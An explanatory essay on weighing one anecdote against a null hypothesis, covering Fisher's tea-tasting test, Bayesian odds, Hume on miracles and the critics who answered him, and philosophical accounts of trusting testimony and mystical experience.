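# Weighing a single anecdote against a scientific null hypothesis, and when to withhold belief

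## Anecdotes, null hypotheses and what counts as evidence

An anecdote is a report of one or a few cases, collected without a plan for comparing them with cases where nothing happened. People learn most of what they know about each other's lives this way, usually without any problem. It is harder to decide whether to believe an anecdote about something unusual, such as a remedy that ought not to work or an ability that nobody ought to have, when scientists have either looked for the thing without finding it or never looked. Philosophers treat this as a question about testimony and about when a person has a right to a belief, while statisticians ask how far one observation should move a probability. Doctors face the question in practice, because they regularly publish case reports, each describing a single patient, and their colleagues must decide whether to prescribe differently. Aronson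 and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, grant that the profession generally regards such reports as poor evidence, but argue that some of them should be rated much more highly.

### Three claims in one sentence

A woman with a headache takes a herbal capsule. Two hours later the pain has gone, and she tells people that the capsule cured her headache. She is making three claims, one about what she felt (pain, then relief), one about what happened (her headache ended within two hours of her swallowing that particular herb) and one about the cause (the herb ended the headache).

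When a woman says that an herb ended her headache, her report is close to the best possible evidence that she felt relief. It is good but fallible evidence of what happened that day, because she may have forgotten the coffee she drank at noon, and the capsule may not contain what the label lists. She has no special authority on the cause. Saying that the herb ended the headache implies that the headache would have continued without it, and she could not observe what would have happened if she had not taken the herb.

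Trials of paracetamol show how often people would wrongly credit a drug for their relief, even when the drug works. Cochrane's *Oral paracetamol for treatment of acute episodic tension-type headache in adults*, a review of trials, covers people with frequent tension headaches who started out in moderate or severe pain. Two hours after taking 1000 mg of paracetamol, 59 in 100 had no pain or only mild pain, as did 49 in 100 of those who took a dummy pill. If all 59 credited the tablet, about 49 of them, or roughly five in six, would be wrong, because they would have felt better on the dummy too. (This assumes that the drug kept nobody in pain who would otherwise have recovered.) If such people took a capsule that does nothing, about half would still sincerely report relief.

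Some of that half may have felt better because they took a pill, while other headaches fade on their own. A comparison with dummy pills cannot separate the two. People can also mistakenly blame a pill for a symptom. Of those on the dummy pill, 9 in 100 reported a side effect, against 10 in 100 on the drug.

None of this shows that the herbal capsule failed. One would expect the woman's relief if the herb worked, and almost as much if it did not. *The value of case reports* lists the same difficulty among the weaknesses of published case reports, noting that a patient may recover in spite of a treatment.

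### The lady and the eight cups

Judging a claim about cause requires working out what would happen if there were no effect. Statisticians call the assumption that there is no effect beyond chance the null hypothesis, and they make it in order to test it. The English statistician Ronald Fisher explained the idea in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) with an example that suits anecdotes unusually well, because he was testing one person's odd claim about herself.

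In the chapter reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She was a real person, Muriel Bristol. *Milk, Tea, and Statistics* points out that a single cup could not have settled the question, since a guesser is right half the time. Fisher's plan therefore uses eight cups, four with the milk first and four with the tea first, in an order decided by cards or dice. She knows there are four of each and has to sort them.

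A guesser would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking all four cups correctly. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four of the eight cups in order, and each set of four appears in 24 different orders, which leaves 70 distinct sets, only one of which is entirely right.

| Milk-first cups she picks correctly | Ways of doing it | Chance for a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
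| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

Fisher adopted the convention of ignoring any result that chance alone would match or beat more than 5% of the time. A perfect sorting meets this standard, because a guesser would manage it only 1 time in 70. Three right out of four does not, because a guesser does at least that well in 17 cases out of 70, or 24%. He insisted on working out these odds before the experiment. With only three cups of each kind, a guesser would get a perfect score 1 time in 20, so if the experimenter meant to disregard results that common, no outcome could count as evidence against guessing.

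The random order matters as much as the counting. Suppose that all the milk-first cups also had sugar in them and the others had none. Anyone could then separate the two groups by sweetness and, by guessing which group was which, would sort the cups perfectly in 35 cases out of 70 with no special ability. A headache that was about to fade anyway can likewise make the herbal capsule seem to work, and the woman at home did not choose at random when to take it.

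One of Fisher's colleagues later recalled that Bristol got all eight cups right, which is itself an anecdote. Fisher would not have rested the case on that one performance. He wrote that one-in-a-million events do happen, about as often as they should, however surprised we are when one happens to us. To show that a phenomenon is real, an experimenter needs "not an isolated record, but a reliable method of procedure", meaning an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result. An ordinary first-person anecdote cannot meet this demanding standard.

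Suppose instead that the lady gets one cup of each kind wrong. This does not show that she cannot taste the difference. Fisher insisted that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved". In a variant that he discusses, chance decides separately how to prepare each of the eight cups. A guesser gets at least seven right 9 times in 256, or 3.5%, so seven is a pass. A taster who can tell the difference, but names only three cups in four correctly, passes only about 37% of the time. In the other 63%, the result is not significant even though she has the ability.

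The tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing* explains that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show it to be true. To argue that there is no effect, a researcher needs other tools, such as equivalence tests or Bayesian methods. Harold Jeffreys, who championed Bayesian methods, thought it a serious defect in Fisher's scheme that a test could count against the null hypothesis but never for it. Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes Jeffreys's complaint that the null hypothesis is merely "set up like a coconut to stand until it is hit".

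### Evidence as a ratio

Jeffreys's alternative rests on Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The prior probability, expressed here as odds, is how likely the claim is before anyone takes the new report into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener gives a claim odds of 1 to 1,000, then hears a report that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1 to 100, so the listener should consider the claim about ten times as likely as before, but still about 99% likely to be false.

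The report is evidence, but far from enough for belief. The right reply to it is "there is not enough evidence for that" rather than "there is no evidence for that", though people often use the two phrases interchangeably. A report provides no evidence when its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that people would come forward with it just as often if the claim were false. If the ratio is 10, three reports would bring odds of 1 to 1,000 up to even, and a fourth would make them 10 to 1 in favour, provided that the reporters reached their stories independently and could not all be making the same mistake. Those conditions are hard to meet in practice.

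The ratio is usually low because the false report rate, which is how often a report of this kind would appear if the claim were false, is high. In the headache case, about 59 users in 100 will feel better in two hours if the herb is as good as paracetamol, and about 49 will if it is useless, so the ratio is 1.2. Someone who gave the herb a 50% chance of working should move only to about 55% after hearing the woman's story, even though the story is true.

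In the tea test, a lady who never made a mistake would be certain to sort the cups perfectly, while a guesser would have a 1 in 70 (1.4%) chance, so the likelihood ratio is 70. A listener who began with odds of 1 to 10 that she had the ability should end at 7 to 1 in her favour. One who began at 1 to 1,000 should end at about 1 to 14 and go on doubting her, although the result is "significant" for both of them. It is therefore a mistake to read the 1.4% as the probability that she was guessing, which is the first misreading listed in *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value*. The 1.4% is the probability of a perfect sorting if she was guessing, and calculating the probability that she was guessing also requires a prior.

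Fisher considered the Bayesian approach an error that statisticians should reject entirely. One real difficulty with the approach is that nobody can look up the correct prior for a claim that scientists have never examined. But listeners still have a prior even if the calculation omits it. The odds form of Bayes' theorem at least lets two people see where they disagree. They may agree that a report multiplies the odds of a claim by ten and differ only over the prior odds, or they may share the same prior odds and differ over how often people tell such stories when the claim is false.

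### Two meanings of "reject", and four responses

The word "reject" causes confusion here because it has a different meaning in statistics. In ordinary speech, to reject a claim is to believe that it is false. In statistics, to reject the null hypothesis is to conclude that the data fit badly with there being no effect. An experimenter who rejects the null hypothesis about the tea has therefore found evidence for the lady's claim, and one who fails to reject it has not concluded that her claim is false.

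Statisticians disagree about whether rejecting a null hypothesis is a matter of belief. Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, criticized an analysis of mouse breeding in which Fisher had obtained a probability below 1% and concluded that the departures from expectation were not due to chance. Neyman objected that this does not follow, since a true null hypothesis will produce such a figure about one time in a hundred. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk. Neyman held that a test ends in "an act of will" to behave in a certain way until more data come in, and that how strict to be depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. He added that people sometimes act against their beliefs. Whenever he took a pleasure trip by air, he was convinced that the aeroplane would not crash, but he bought the insurance anyway. Someone might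 likewise try the herbal capsule without believing in it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* distinguishes three attitudes to a claim: believing it, disbelieving it, and withholding belief, which philosophers also call suspending judgment. Most people would withhold belief on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Someone who has never considered a claim has none of these attitudes to it. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, gives the example of whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, a question on which her readers had no view until she raised it. The difference between disbelieving a claim and never having considered it matters for reports of strange experiences, because people tend to say "science rejects it" about things scientists have never looked into.

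Someone who has heard a report has now considered its claim, and there are four competing views on how to respond. Some writers advise disbelieving an improbable report until there is strong evidence for it. Others would trust a person's account of her own experience unless they found a particular reason to doubt it. More cautious people withhold belief while the evidence is thin, neither accepting the report nor calling it false. Aronson and Hauben, writing about harm from drugs, argue that one case can be enough if it is documented well enough.

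## The case for disbelieving improbable reports

The best-known argument for disbelieving improbable reports comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. According to John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Hume thought of it as a young man in France, while a priest at a Jesuit college was trying to convince him of a local miracle. The priest objected that the argument could not be sound, because it would also count against the miracles in the Gospels, and Hume ironically accepted this as a sufficient answer. He left the argument out of his first book for fear of giving offence, then published it in 1748 as "Of Miracles" in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. His target was religion, but most of his reasoning applies to a report of anything unusual.

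### Hume's argument

According to Hume, experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and it is fallible. Someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well but will sometimes be wrong. A wise man therefore "proportions his belief to the evidence". If things have gone one way a hundred times and the other way fifty times, he expects the more common outcome, but with some doubt. If the count is a hundred to one, he can be fairly sure.

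Hume argues that we trust testimony only because experience has taught us that most people remember things fairly well, prefer to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. A listener should therefore trust a report as far as similar reports have proved true before. Hume becomes suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, stand to gain, hesitate, or insist too strongly.

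Hume is also suspicious of testimony when the reported event is unusual. The listener knows from experience that witnesses usually tell the truth but that such events seldom happen, and each piece of evidence weakens the other. The Romans had a saying that they would not believe such a story even from Cato, a statesman whose word carried great authority.

The extreme case is a miracle, which Hume defines as a violation of the laws of nature. A dead man coming back to life would be a miracle, because in Hume's view nobody in any age or country has observed it, whereas apparently healthy men do die suddenly now and then. Hume calls an argument from experience without exceptions a "proof", so by definition there is a proof against every miracle. If the testimony for a miracle is so good that it also amounts to a proof, we should accept the stronger one, but with less confidence than if it were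 unopposed.

Hume therefore adopts the maxim that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". When someone tells him that he saw a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is lying or mistaken or that it really happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. He disbelieves the story, which goes further than withholding belief, but he need not call the witness a liar, because honest people make mistakes.

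### From Laplace to Sagan

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used probability to argue that stranger events need stronger proof. According to Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012), a history of the saying that Carl Sagan later made famous, he reasoned that a witness to a strange event may be lying or mistaken, and that the less probable the event is, the more probable these explanations are by comparison. Laplace thought common sense and calculation both refuted the view that a witness deserves the same trust whatever she reports, which some writers had defended on the grounds that seeing something extraordinary is much like seeing something ordinary.

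Both believers and sceptics have used the saying. A critic of the Quakers wrote in 1824 that their prophetesses should show miraculous powers before anyone obeyed them, because extraordinary claims need extraordinary proofs. In 1911 James Coates, an enthusiast for spirit photography, wrote that "extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence", then offered his own evidence that written messages had appeared on unexposed photographic plates. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi gave the sceptic's version in 1975. He compared a man who says he saw two people shaking hands last Saturday with another who says he saw two people floating in the air. The first man may be the one lying, but Truzzi thought scientists were right to ask for more proof from the second, because accepting his claim would mean radically rebuilding their view of nature.

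Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, notes that the American astronomer Sagan popularized the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979 but never defined "extraordinary". Deming adds that people have since used the saying to discredit research on scientific anomalies and even to cast doubt on well-supported mainstream hypotheses.

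A claim that seems extraordinary to one person may not surprise another. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, Marco Zorzi discusses a paper claiming that honeybees can do arithmetic. He found the claim interesting but not extraordinary, because he knew of theoretical work in which basic number skills emerged in almost randomly wired neural networks. A colleague had suggested that a journal print extraordinary claims in a separate "Speculation" section. Zorzi objected that reviewers would have to rate how extraordinary a claim was, and he thought the plan would do more harm than good.

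Deming follows Hume in defining an extraordinary claim much more strictly, as one that a massive amount of existing evidence directly contradicts. Being new or unpopular is not enough. Bayes' rule supports this restriction. For a claim to become more probable than not, the likelihood ratio of the new evidence must exceed the odds against the claim, so odds of a million to one against require a ratio of more than a million. But a listener needs grounds for setting the odds that long, such as many people having looked in the right places and found nothing. If nobody has looked, the long odds may reflect only his own surprise.

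Some claims sound extraordinary without being so in this sense. Sean McMahon's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example that everyone regularly inhales molecules from Julius Caesar's dying breath. A breath contains about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and the atmosphere contains about as many breaths, so once Caesar's breath had mixed evenly, every lungful contained about one of its molecules. Textbook figures and a little arithmetic establish this, so the claim was already probable to anyone who knew the figures.

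On the Bayesian reading, extraordinary evidence is evidence that would rarely appear if the claim were false. Deming takes it to mean an extraordinarily large number of observations. That is one way to get a high likelihood ratio, but a single line in a newspaper can also be enough to justify belief in something that had one chance in 10,000 of happening.

### A test for a rare condition

Hume's maxim works well for a medical test with a yes-or-no answer. In an example from Peter Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), one person in a million has a certain genetic condition, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. A man called Fred tests positive. On these figures he probably doesn't have the condition, although most people would think he very probably does. If a billion people took the test, about 1,000 people with the condition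 would test positive, along with about a million people without it.

| Result | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 999 | 999,999 |
| Negative | 1 | 998,999,001 |

Only 999 of the 1,000,998 people who test positive have the condition, or 1 in 1,002. Fred's result is almost certainly wrong, because test errors are a thousand times as common as the condition.

Hume's maxim gives the same answer. Let m be the probability of the event and f the probability that the testimony is false. The event happens and the witness truthfully reports it with probability m × (1 − f). The event does not happen and the witness falsely reports it with probability (1 − m) × f. A true report is more probable than a false one only if m is greater than f, which is Hume's requirement that the testimony's falsehood be less probable than the event. Here m is one in a million and f is one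 in a thousand, so Fred should not believe that he has the condition.

Still, he would be foolish to ignore the result, since it has raised the probability about a thousandfold. If a second, unrelated test of the same accuracy also came back positive, the probability would be about 50%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later made this kind of mistake famous as the base-rate fallacy, in which people focus on the individual result and forget how rare the condition is. Millican credits Hume with anticipating them by more than two centuries.

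Earman considers the maxim true but useless, because he takes it to mean only that testimony does not make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. Millican replies that Hume was weighing how often testimony of a certain kind is false against how rare the event is. Fred's case supports Millican's reading. Fred learns nothing by asking whether the test result makes it more probable than not that he has the condition, but he can work out the answer from the test's error rate and the condition's frequency.

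### Price's lottery

Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes' work on probability published, attacked Hume's argument in 1767. He pointed out that people believe the newspaper when it prints the winning number of a lottery, however many tickets there are. In a large lottery, any particular ticket is far less likely to win than the newspaper is to make a mistake, so by Hume's maxim nobody should believe the printed result.

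Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025) illustrates the objection with a lottery of 10,000 tickets. The local newspaper prints the right winning number 99 times in 100, and otherwise prints a wrong one at random. A reader finds her own number in the newspaper. Her ticket had a 0.01% chance of winning and the newspaper has a 1% chance of being wrong, so by Hume's maxim she should disbelieve the report.

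Suppose, though, that there are a million such draws. Her number wins about 100 of them, and the newspaper reports this correctly 99 times. Other numbers win the remaining 999,900, and the newspaper gets 1% of those draws, or 9,999, wrong. Each error could name any of 9,999 losing tickets, so on average only one names hers. Her number therefore appears in the paper about 100 times, and 99 of those reports are true, so she should be 99% confident that she has won.

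Hume mistakenly counted the probability of any error against a report, when he should have counted only errors that would produce that particular report. The two probabilities are the same for the genetic test, because the only possible mistake about a healthy person is a positive result. If there are three equally likely wrong answers, Hume overestimates the probability of the relevant error threefold, and in the lottery he overestimates it by a factor of 9,999.

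The same problem arises with everyday news. Millican imagines hearing the BBC announce in April 1967 that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National steeplechase after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. If one announcement in twenty contained a mistake, mistakes would be far more common than races with that winner and that accident. A listener should still believe the announcement, because a mistake would hardly ever produce that particular story.

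Price also went too far in holding that an honest witness's general reliability carries over to whatever she reports. Earman uses an example of Laplace's to show that it does not always do so. An urn contains 999 black balls and one white one, and an honest witness mistakes the colour one time in ten. In 10,000 draws, the white ball would come up about 10 times and she would call it white about 9 times, but she would also call a black ball white about 999 times. So when she says "white", the probability that she is right is 1 in 112. As with the genetic test, all her mistakes about black balls produce the same wrong answer.

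A motive to lie can also concentrate false reports on one answer. If the person announcing the lottery result has a side bet on ticket 79, her announcement that 79 has won deserves much less trust. Earman's *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993) notes that Price accepted this and thought improbable events make testimony doubtful mainly because they tempt people to deceive.

Hume wrote to Price that Price's case was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", and asked for more time to consider it. Early editions of the *Enquiry* said that no testimony for a miracle could ever amount to a probability. In 1768 Hume changed this to say that none ever had. Earman wonders whether Price prompted the change, but finds the evidence unclear.

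### Millican's repair

Millican changes what the listener compares in Hume's test. In his version, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that very event would be even less probable than the event itself. In the lottery, a false report that the reader's ticket has won has a probability of 0.0001%, below her 0.01% chance of winning, so she can believe it. In Fred's case, a false positive has a probability of 0.1%, above the one-in-a-million chance that he has the condition, so he should not believe the result.

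The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let m again be the probability of the event, a the probability that the witness reports it if it happens, and r the false report rate. After the report, the event is more probable than not if m × a is greater than (1 − m) × r. When m is less than 1 − a, the probability that the event goes unreported if it happens, this requires r to be smaller than m. Even then r may not be small enough, because if witnesses report only one in ten of the events they see, r must be below about a tenth of m.

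Applying this rule requires some knowledge of how people come to make false reports. Millican gives the example of someone gazing across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight, who may be more likely to mistake a log for a monster than a monster for a log. Hume thought that people are strongly drawn to the marvellous, so even an honest observer with good eyesight could have a high false report rate for monsters. How high such rates are in practice is a question for psychologists. Millican therefore finds the second half of Hume's essay more convincing, which discusses people's love of wonder and their readiness to deceive for a holy cause.

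It also matters how many different false stories a witness might have told. A man who says he saw a ghost is like the witness at the urn, because many people who misperceive a curtain in the dark will report much the same thing. Suppose instead he says a ghost gave him the combination of a safe he had never seen, and he then opens the safe. He is more like the newspaper, since an invented story would almost never include the right combination. The listener should still consider whether he could have learned it in some ordinary way, which would now account for most of the false report rate.

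### When a strange story discredits the witness

A strange story often lowers people's opinion of the person who tells it. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, defending Hume, imagined a man called Henry who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, until his listeners stop believing any of them. Fogelin attributed their disbelief to the improbability of everything Henry had said. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, Lydia McGrew (2025) argues that improbability alone does not discredit a witness.

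In her model, a witness announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets. There is a 75% chance that she tells the truth, and if she does not, she is equally likely to name any of the 99 losing tickets. She says that ticket 1 won. The probability of her saying so was 75% if it did win and 1 in 396 (25% divided by 99) if it did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75 × 396, or 297 to 1. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the odds are now 297 to 99, or 3 to 1, and the probability that ticket 1 won has risen from 1% to 75%. The probability that she told the truth is still 75%, as it was before she spoke, because any other ticket would have been just as improbable.

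Suppose that a colleague of hers, equally reliable and unaware of what she said, announces that ticket 2 won. Before he speaks, a listener who heard her announcement gives ticket 2 only a 1 in 396 chance. His report raises this to about 43% but lowers the probability that he told the truth from 75% to 43%. The probability that she told the truth also falls to 43%, and the other 98 tickets share the remaining 14%. A listener can therefore be right to trust a witness less because of his story while finding the story much more probable than before.

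The colleague loses credibility because he named an outcome that was much less probable than an available alternative. McGrew calls such outcomes improbable "by type". If a friend says that she met a neighbour called June walking a collie called Daisy, the details are improbable, but so are the details of any other encounter with a dog. If she says that June was walking an elephant, she has named something much less probable than the ordinary sights of a walk. Reports of miracles and alien abductions are usually improbable in this way. Fogelin was therefore right that such reports tend to discredit a witness, and McGrew warns defenders of miracles against relying too heavily on the analogy with a fair lottery.

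Motives can matter even more than the prior probability. McGrew imagines a witness whose brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her unless she announces it as the winner. On McGrew's figures, the probability that she is telling the truth falls from 75% to 8% if she announces ticket 1, and rises to 83% if she names another ticket.

A second witness can restore the first one's lost credibility. In another version of the case, ticket 1 again belongs to the brother and starts with a 75% chance of winning. When the sister names ticket 2, the probability that she has told the truth falls from 82.5% to 56%. If an independent witness who is right 75% of the time then names ticket 2 as well, that probability rises to 99.7%. McGrew warns that her results do not excuse confirmation bias, in which people believe only witnesses who agree with them.

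### The prince who did not believe in ice

Hume's critics had an awkward example of someone who disbelieved an improbable report and was wrong. John Locke had told of a king of Siam who heard from a Dutch ambassador that water in Holland sometimes became solid. In Hume's version, added to the *Enquiry* in 1750, an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost. Hume said that the prince "reasoned justly", and that it naturally took very strong testimony to change his mind.

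Hume had to explain why testimony could establish ice but not a resurrection. He argued in a footnote that ice was extraordinary to the prince but not miraculous. The people of Sumatra had always seen liquid water in their own climate, but they had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not "reasonably be positive" about what would happen to it there. For Hume, frost did not conform to the prince's experience, but it was not contrary to it.

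George Campbell, in 1762, and many later critics have found this distinction specious. Solid water seems as contrary to the experience of a man who has known only liquid water as a resurrection is to everyone else's. Earman adds that appealing to humanity's collective experience doesn't help Hume. If our species arose in the hot climate of Africa, there was a time when everyone alive was in the prince's position. And if the prince was wrong to reason from warm places to cold ones, the same objection would apply to any prediction, since every new case differs from past ones in time, place or some other respect.

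Nathan Rockwood, in *Two (Failed) Versions of Hume's Argument Against Miracles*, makes a similar point from the theist's side. Past cases are evidence about a new case only if they are relevantly similar to it, and a believer in miracles denies that ordinary deaths resemble one in which God intervenes. But anyone could protect any claim by calling its circumstances special. The reply is stronger if the speaker can name the difference and give a reason to think it matters. For ice the difference was temperature, and Earman points out that the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden as they cooled. These analogies are good reasons to give freezing some probability from the start. Analogies can be stretched, though, and Earman admits that someone could equally treat near-death experiences as an analogy for resurrection.

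### Whether the rule blocks discoveries

Earman makes the more general accusation that Hume's principles would bring scientific inquiry to a halt. He takes Hume to mean that uniform experience makes a law of nature certain, so an exception has zero probability. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Yet physicists spend time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever verified, and the search would make no sense if they considered such decay impossible.

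Millican rejects this interpretation. In a 1761 letter, Hume wrote that proofs from experience come in degrees, and that "when a weaker proof is opposed to a stronger, it is overcome". This leaves room for an exception to a law, but it also means that miracles differ from surprising events only in degree, and that strong enough testimony could in principle establish either. Earman welcomes that conclusion. He thinks a good theory of evidence must make it possible to establish that a UFO has landed or that a man has walked on water, while giving little credence to most, and perhaps all, of the actual reports.

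Hume imagines two cases. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, he would believe it and look for the cause. But if all the historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, lain buried for a month and then returned to rule for three more years, he would conclude that her death had been faked. Rockwood suspects that Hume accepts the darkness only because he does not regard it as a real violation of the laws of nature. Millican's rule provides another possible reason for treating the cases differently, since a royal court could conceivably stage a death, but it is very hard to see how people all over the world could falsely agree on eight days of darkness.

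The rule slows discoveries down without preventing them, as the prince's case illustrates with some invented numbers. Suppose he gives ice odds of 1 to 10,000, that any traveller from a cold country would tell him about ice if it existed, and that one traveller in 200 would tell the same story if it did not. After hearing one traveller, he should put the probability of ice at about 2% and continue to disbelieve. A second traveller from a different country, who had never met the first, would raise it to 80%, and a third to over 99%. If the travellers had all come on the same ship, the second and third would add much less. Millican points out that witnesses must be independent and that the listener must have good reason to think they are.

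## The case for trusting what people say they experienced

Hume thought the Indian prince should ask how reliable travellers are before believing one of them about ice. Thomas Reid thought that trust comes first. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he held that people are innately disposed to believe what others tell them, a tendency he called the principle of credulity. He argued that if we learned to trust by noticing how often people are right, trust would grow with experience, and small children would be the hardest people to convince. In fact they are the easiest, and experience makes them more careful.

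Hume could accept all this and still ask whether adults are entitled to keep the habit. Reid answered that testimony is in the same position as the senses. People rely on their eyesight without first checking it, and they could hardly check it without looking at something.

### Checking testimony without using it

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady developed this reply in *Testimony* (1992) against Hume's claim that we trust people because we have found them reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difficulty with someone who wants to confirm that Alice tells the truth. She may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly about Bill. Eventually she either comes back to Alice or has to keep finding new people to ask. She cannot avoid this by checking everything herself, because nobody has time to confirm much history, medicine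 or biology in person. Even if she looks up her own date of birth on her birth certificate, she is trusting a registrar.

Coady also doubted that a community's reports could be mostly false. An explorer could learn its language only by matching what people said to what was in front of them. If the two never matched, she would have no reason to think they were reporting anything. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes his conclusion as a kind of fundamentalism, in which testimony is a source of knowledge much like perception, memory and deduction.

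If Coady is right, nobody can start by doubting everyone, but a listener can still doubt a particular person on a particular subject. The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too varied to treat as one kind of thing. People are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics. She thinks a listener needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. Her critics reply that a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows next to nothing about him.

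The usual objection to default trust is that it makes people gullible. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but also no reason to think that aliens write truthful diaries. Believing it would be irrational, so having no reason to doubt a report cannot be enough to justify believing it.

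On reports of strange experiences, though, defenders of default trust are closer to Hume than they seem. They agree that a listener should stop trusting a report when she has good reason to think it false, and strong evidence against the reported event is such a reason. Their disagreement with Hume is about events nobody has investigated, where the listener has neither evidence against the claim nor a record of how often such stories are wrong.

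### Swinburne's two principles

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne turned Reid's attitude into two rules, which he uses to argue that religious experiences are evidence for God (Sanderson, *Arguments from Religious Experience*, 2025). Under the principle of credulity, if it seems to someone that a thing is present, it probably is, unless she has special reason for doubt. Under the principle of testimony, things are probably as other people describe them, with the same exception. Swinburne's examples in *Religious Experience and the Existence of God* include a newspaper report of an earthquake in Turkey, and he sees no justification for refusing to apply the principles to religious experiences too. He needs the second principle to persuade unbelievers, because an argument that relied on the reader's own experience of God would persuade only people who had already had one (Imperfect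 Cognitions, *The epistemology of religious testimony*, 2015).

Swinburne accepts four kinds of reason to doubt a reported experience. Suppose a walker says he saw a wolf in an English wood. A listener may doubt him because he had been drinking, or because walkers in that wood have often mistaken huskies for wolves. She may know that wolves died out in England centuries ago. Or she may accept that a wolf was in the wood but have reason to think he saw a dog.

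The record of huskies is evidence about the false report rate, and the extinction of English wolves lowers the prior probability. Swinburne's exceptions therefore allow all the evidence that a follower of Hume would want to count. But he puts the burden of proof on the doubter, and thinks the report stands until the doubter produces such a reason. Someone using Bayes' rule cannot wait for one, because she has to estimate the false report rate even when nobody has measured it. If she thinks the rate is probably high, Swinburne would ask for her evidence.

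### What the teller has that the listener lacks

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, thought that a person who has an experience has more right to believe in it than the people she tells. Sanderson (2024), in *William James on Mystical Experience*, quotes his view from 1902 that mystical states are rightly "absolutely authoritative over the individuals to whom they come". James held that outsiders have no duty to accept these states uncritically, and that a mystic can ask them to admit, at most, that such states "establish a presumption".

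James defends the first half by arguing that mystical states are as direct for those who have them as any sensation, and everyone relies on sensations. He defends the second by pointing out that mystics disagree. He found mystical experience combined with dualism in one school of Indian philosophy and with belief in the unity of all things in another, and concluded that the feeling has no specific intellectual content. Swinburne replies that people of different religions are describing the same reality in different vocabularies. But Sanderson notes that a Buddhist could equally say that the Christian God is another name for Nirvana. If we can trust only what the reports have in common, each one supports much less than its teller claimed.

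Teller and listener could disagree reasonably even if no two mystics ever contradicted each other. Suppose both start by giving some event odds of 1 to 100, and that a person who lived through it would certainly say so. If it did not happen, 1 person in 1,000 would sincerely but mistakenly think it had, and another 9 in 1,000 would invent or embroider the story. The teller knows that she has not made it up, so she need only consider the 1 in 1,000. Her likelihood ratio is 1,000, and she should end at 10 to 1 in favour, or about 91%. The listener has to allow for all 10 in 1,000. His ratio is 100, which takes him only to even odds. (The figures are invented.)

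The gap narrows as the listener learns that she is honest. James thought it could never close completely for mystical states, because no report conveys them adequately, just as nobody can explain being in love to someone who has never felt it. Sometimes the listener has the better evidence. If he knows that the tablets she started last week cause vivid dreams, and she does not, he should give her experience less weight than she does.

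Swinburne thinks the outsider is only slightly worse off, since he has the testimony of many people. A lone witness is in a harder position. Mawson (2012) uses H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", in which a sighted man called Nunez finds a valley where everyone has been blind for generations. The people there can reasonably ignore what he says about seeing, but a blind person in our society cannot, because sighted people are numerous and their accounts largely agree. Nunez tries to prove himself by announcing that a man called Pedro is about to arrive, but the prediction fails because Pedro turns onto another path.

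In *The appearance of God*, Burns rejects both of Swinburne's principles but still holds that religious experiences are evidence of God for those who have them, a view closer to James's.

### Whether confidence counts

People who report strange experiences are often completely certain, and listeners tend to find this persuasive. But certainty is evidence only to the extent that people are more often certain when they are right. Suppose 90 in 100 people whose experience was genuine are sure of it, and so are 80 in 100 of those who were mistaken. Certainty then has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 80, or about 1.1, so it barely raises the odds that the experience was genuine. Hesitation changes the odds more, because 10 in 100 of the first group hesitate and 20 in 100 of the second, so it halves them.

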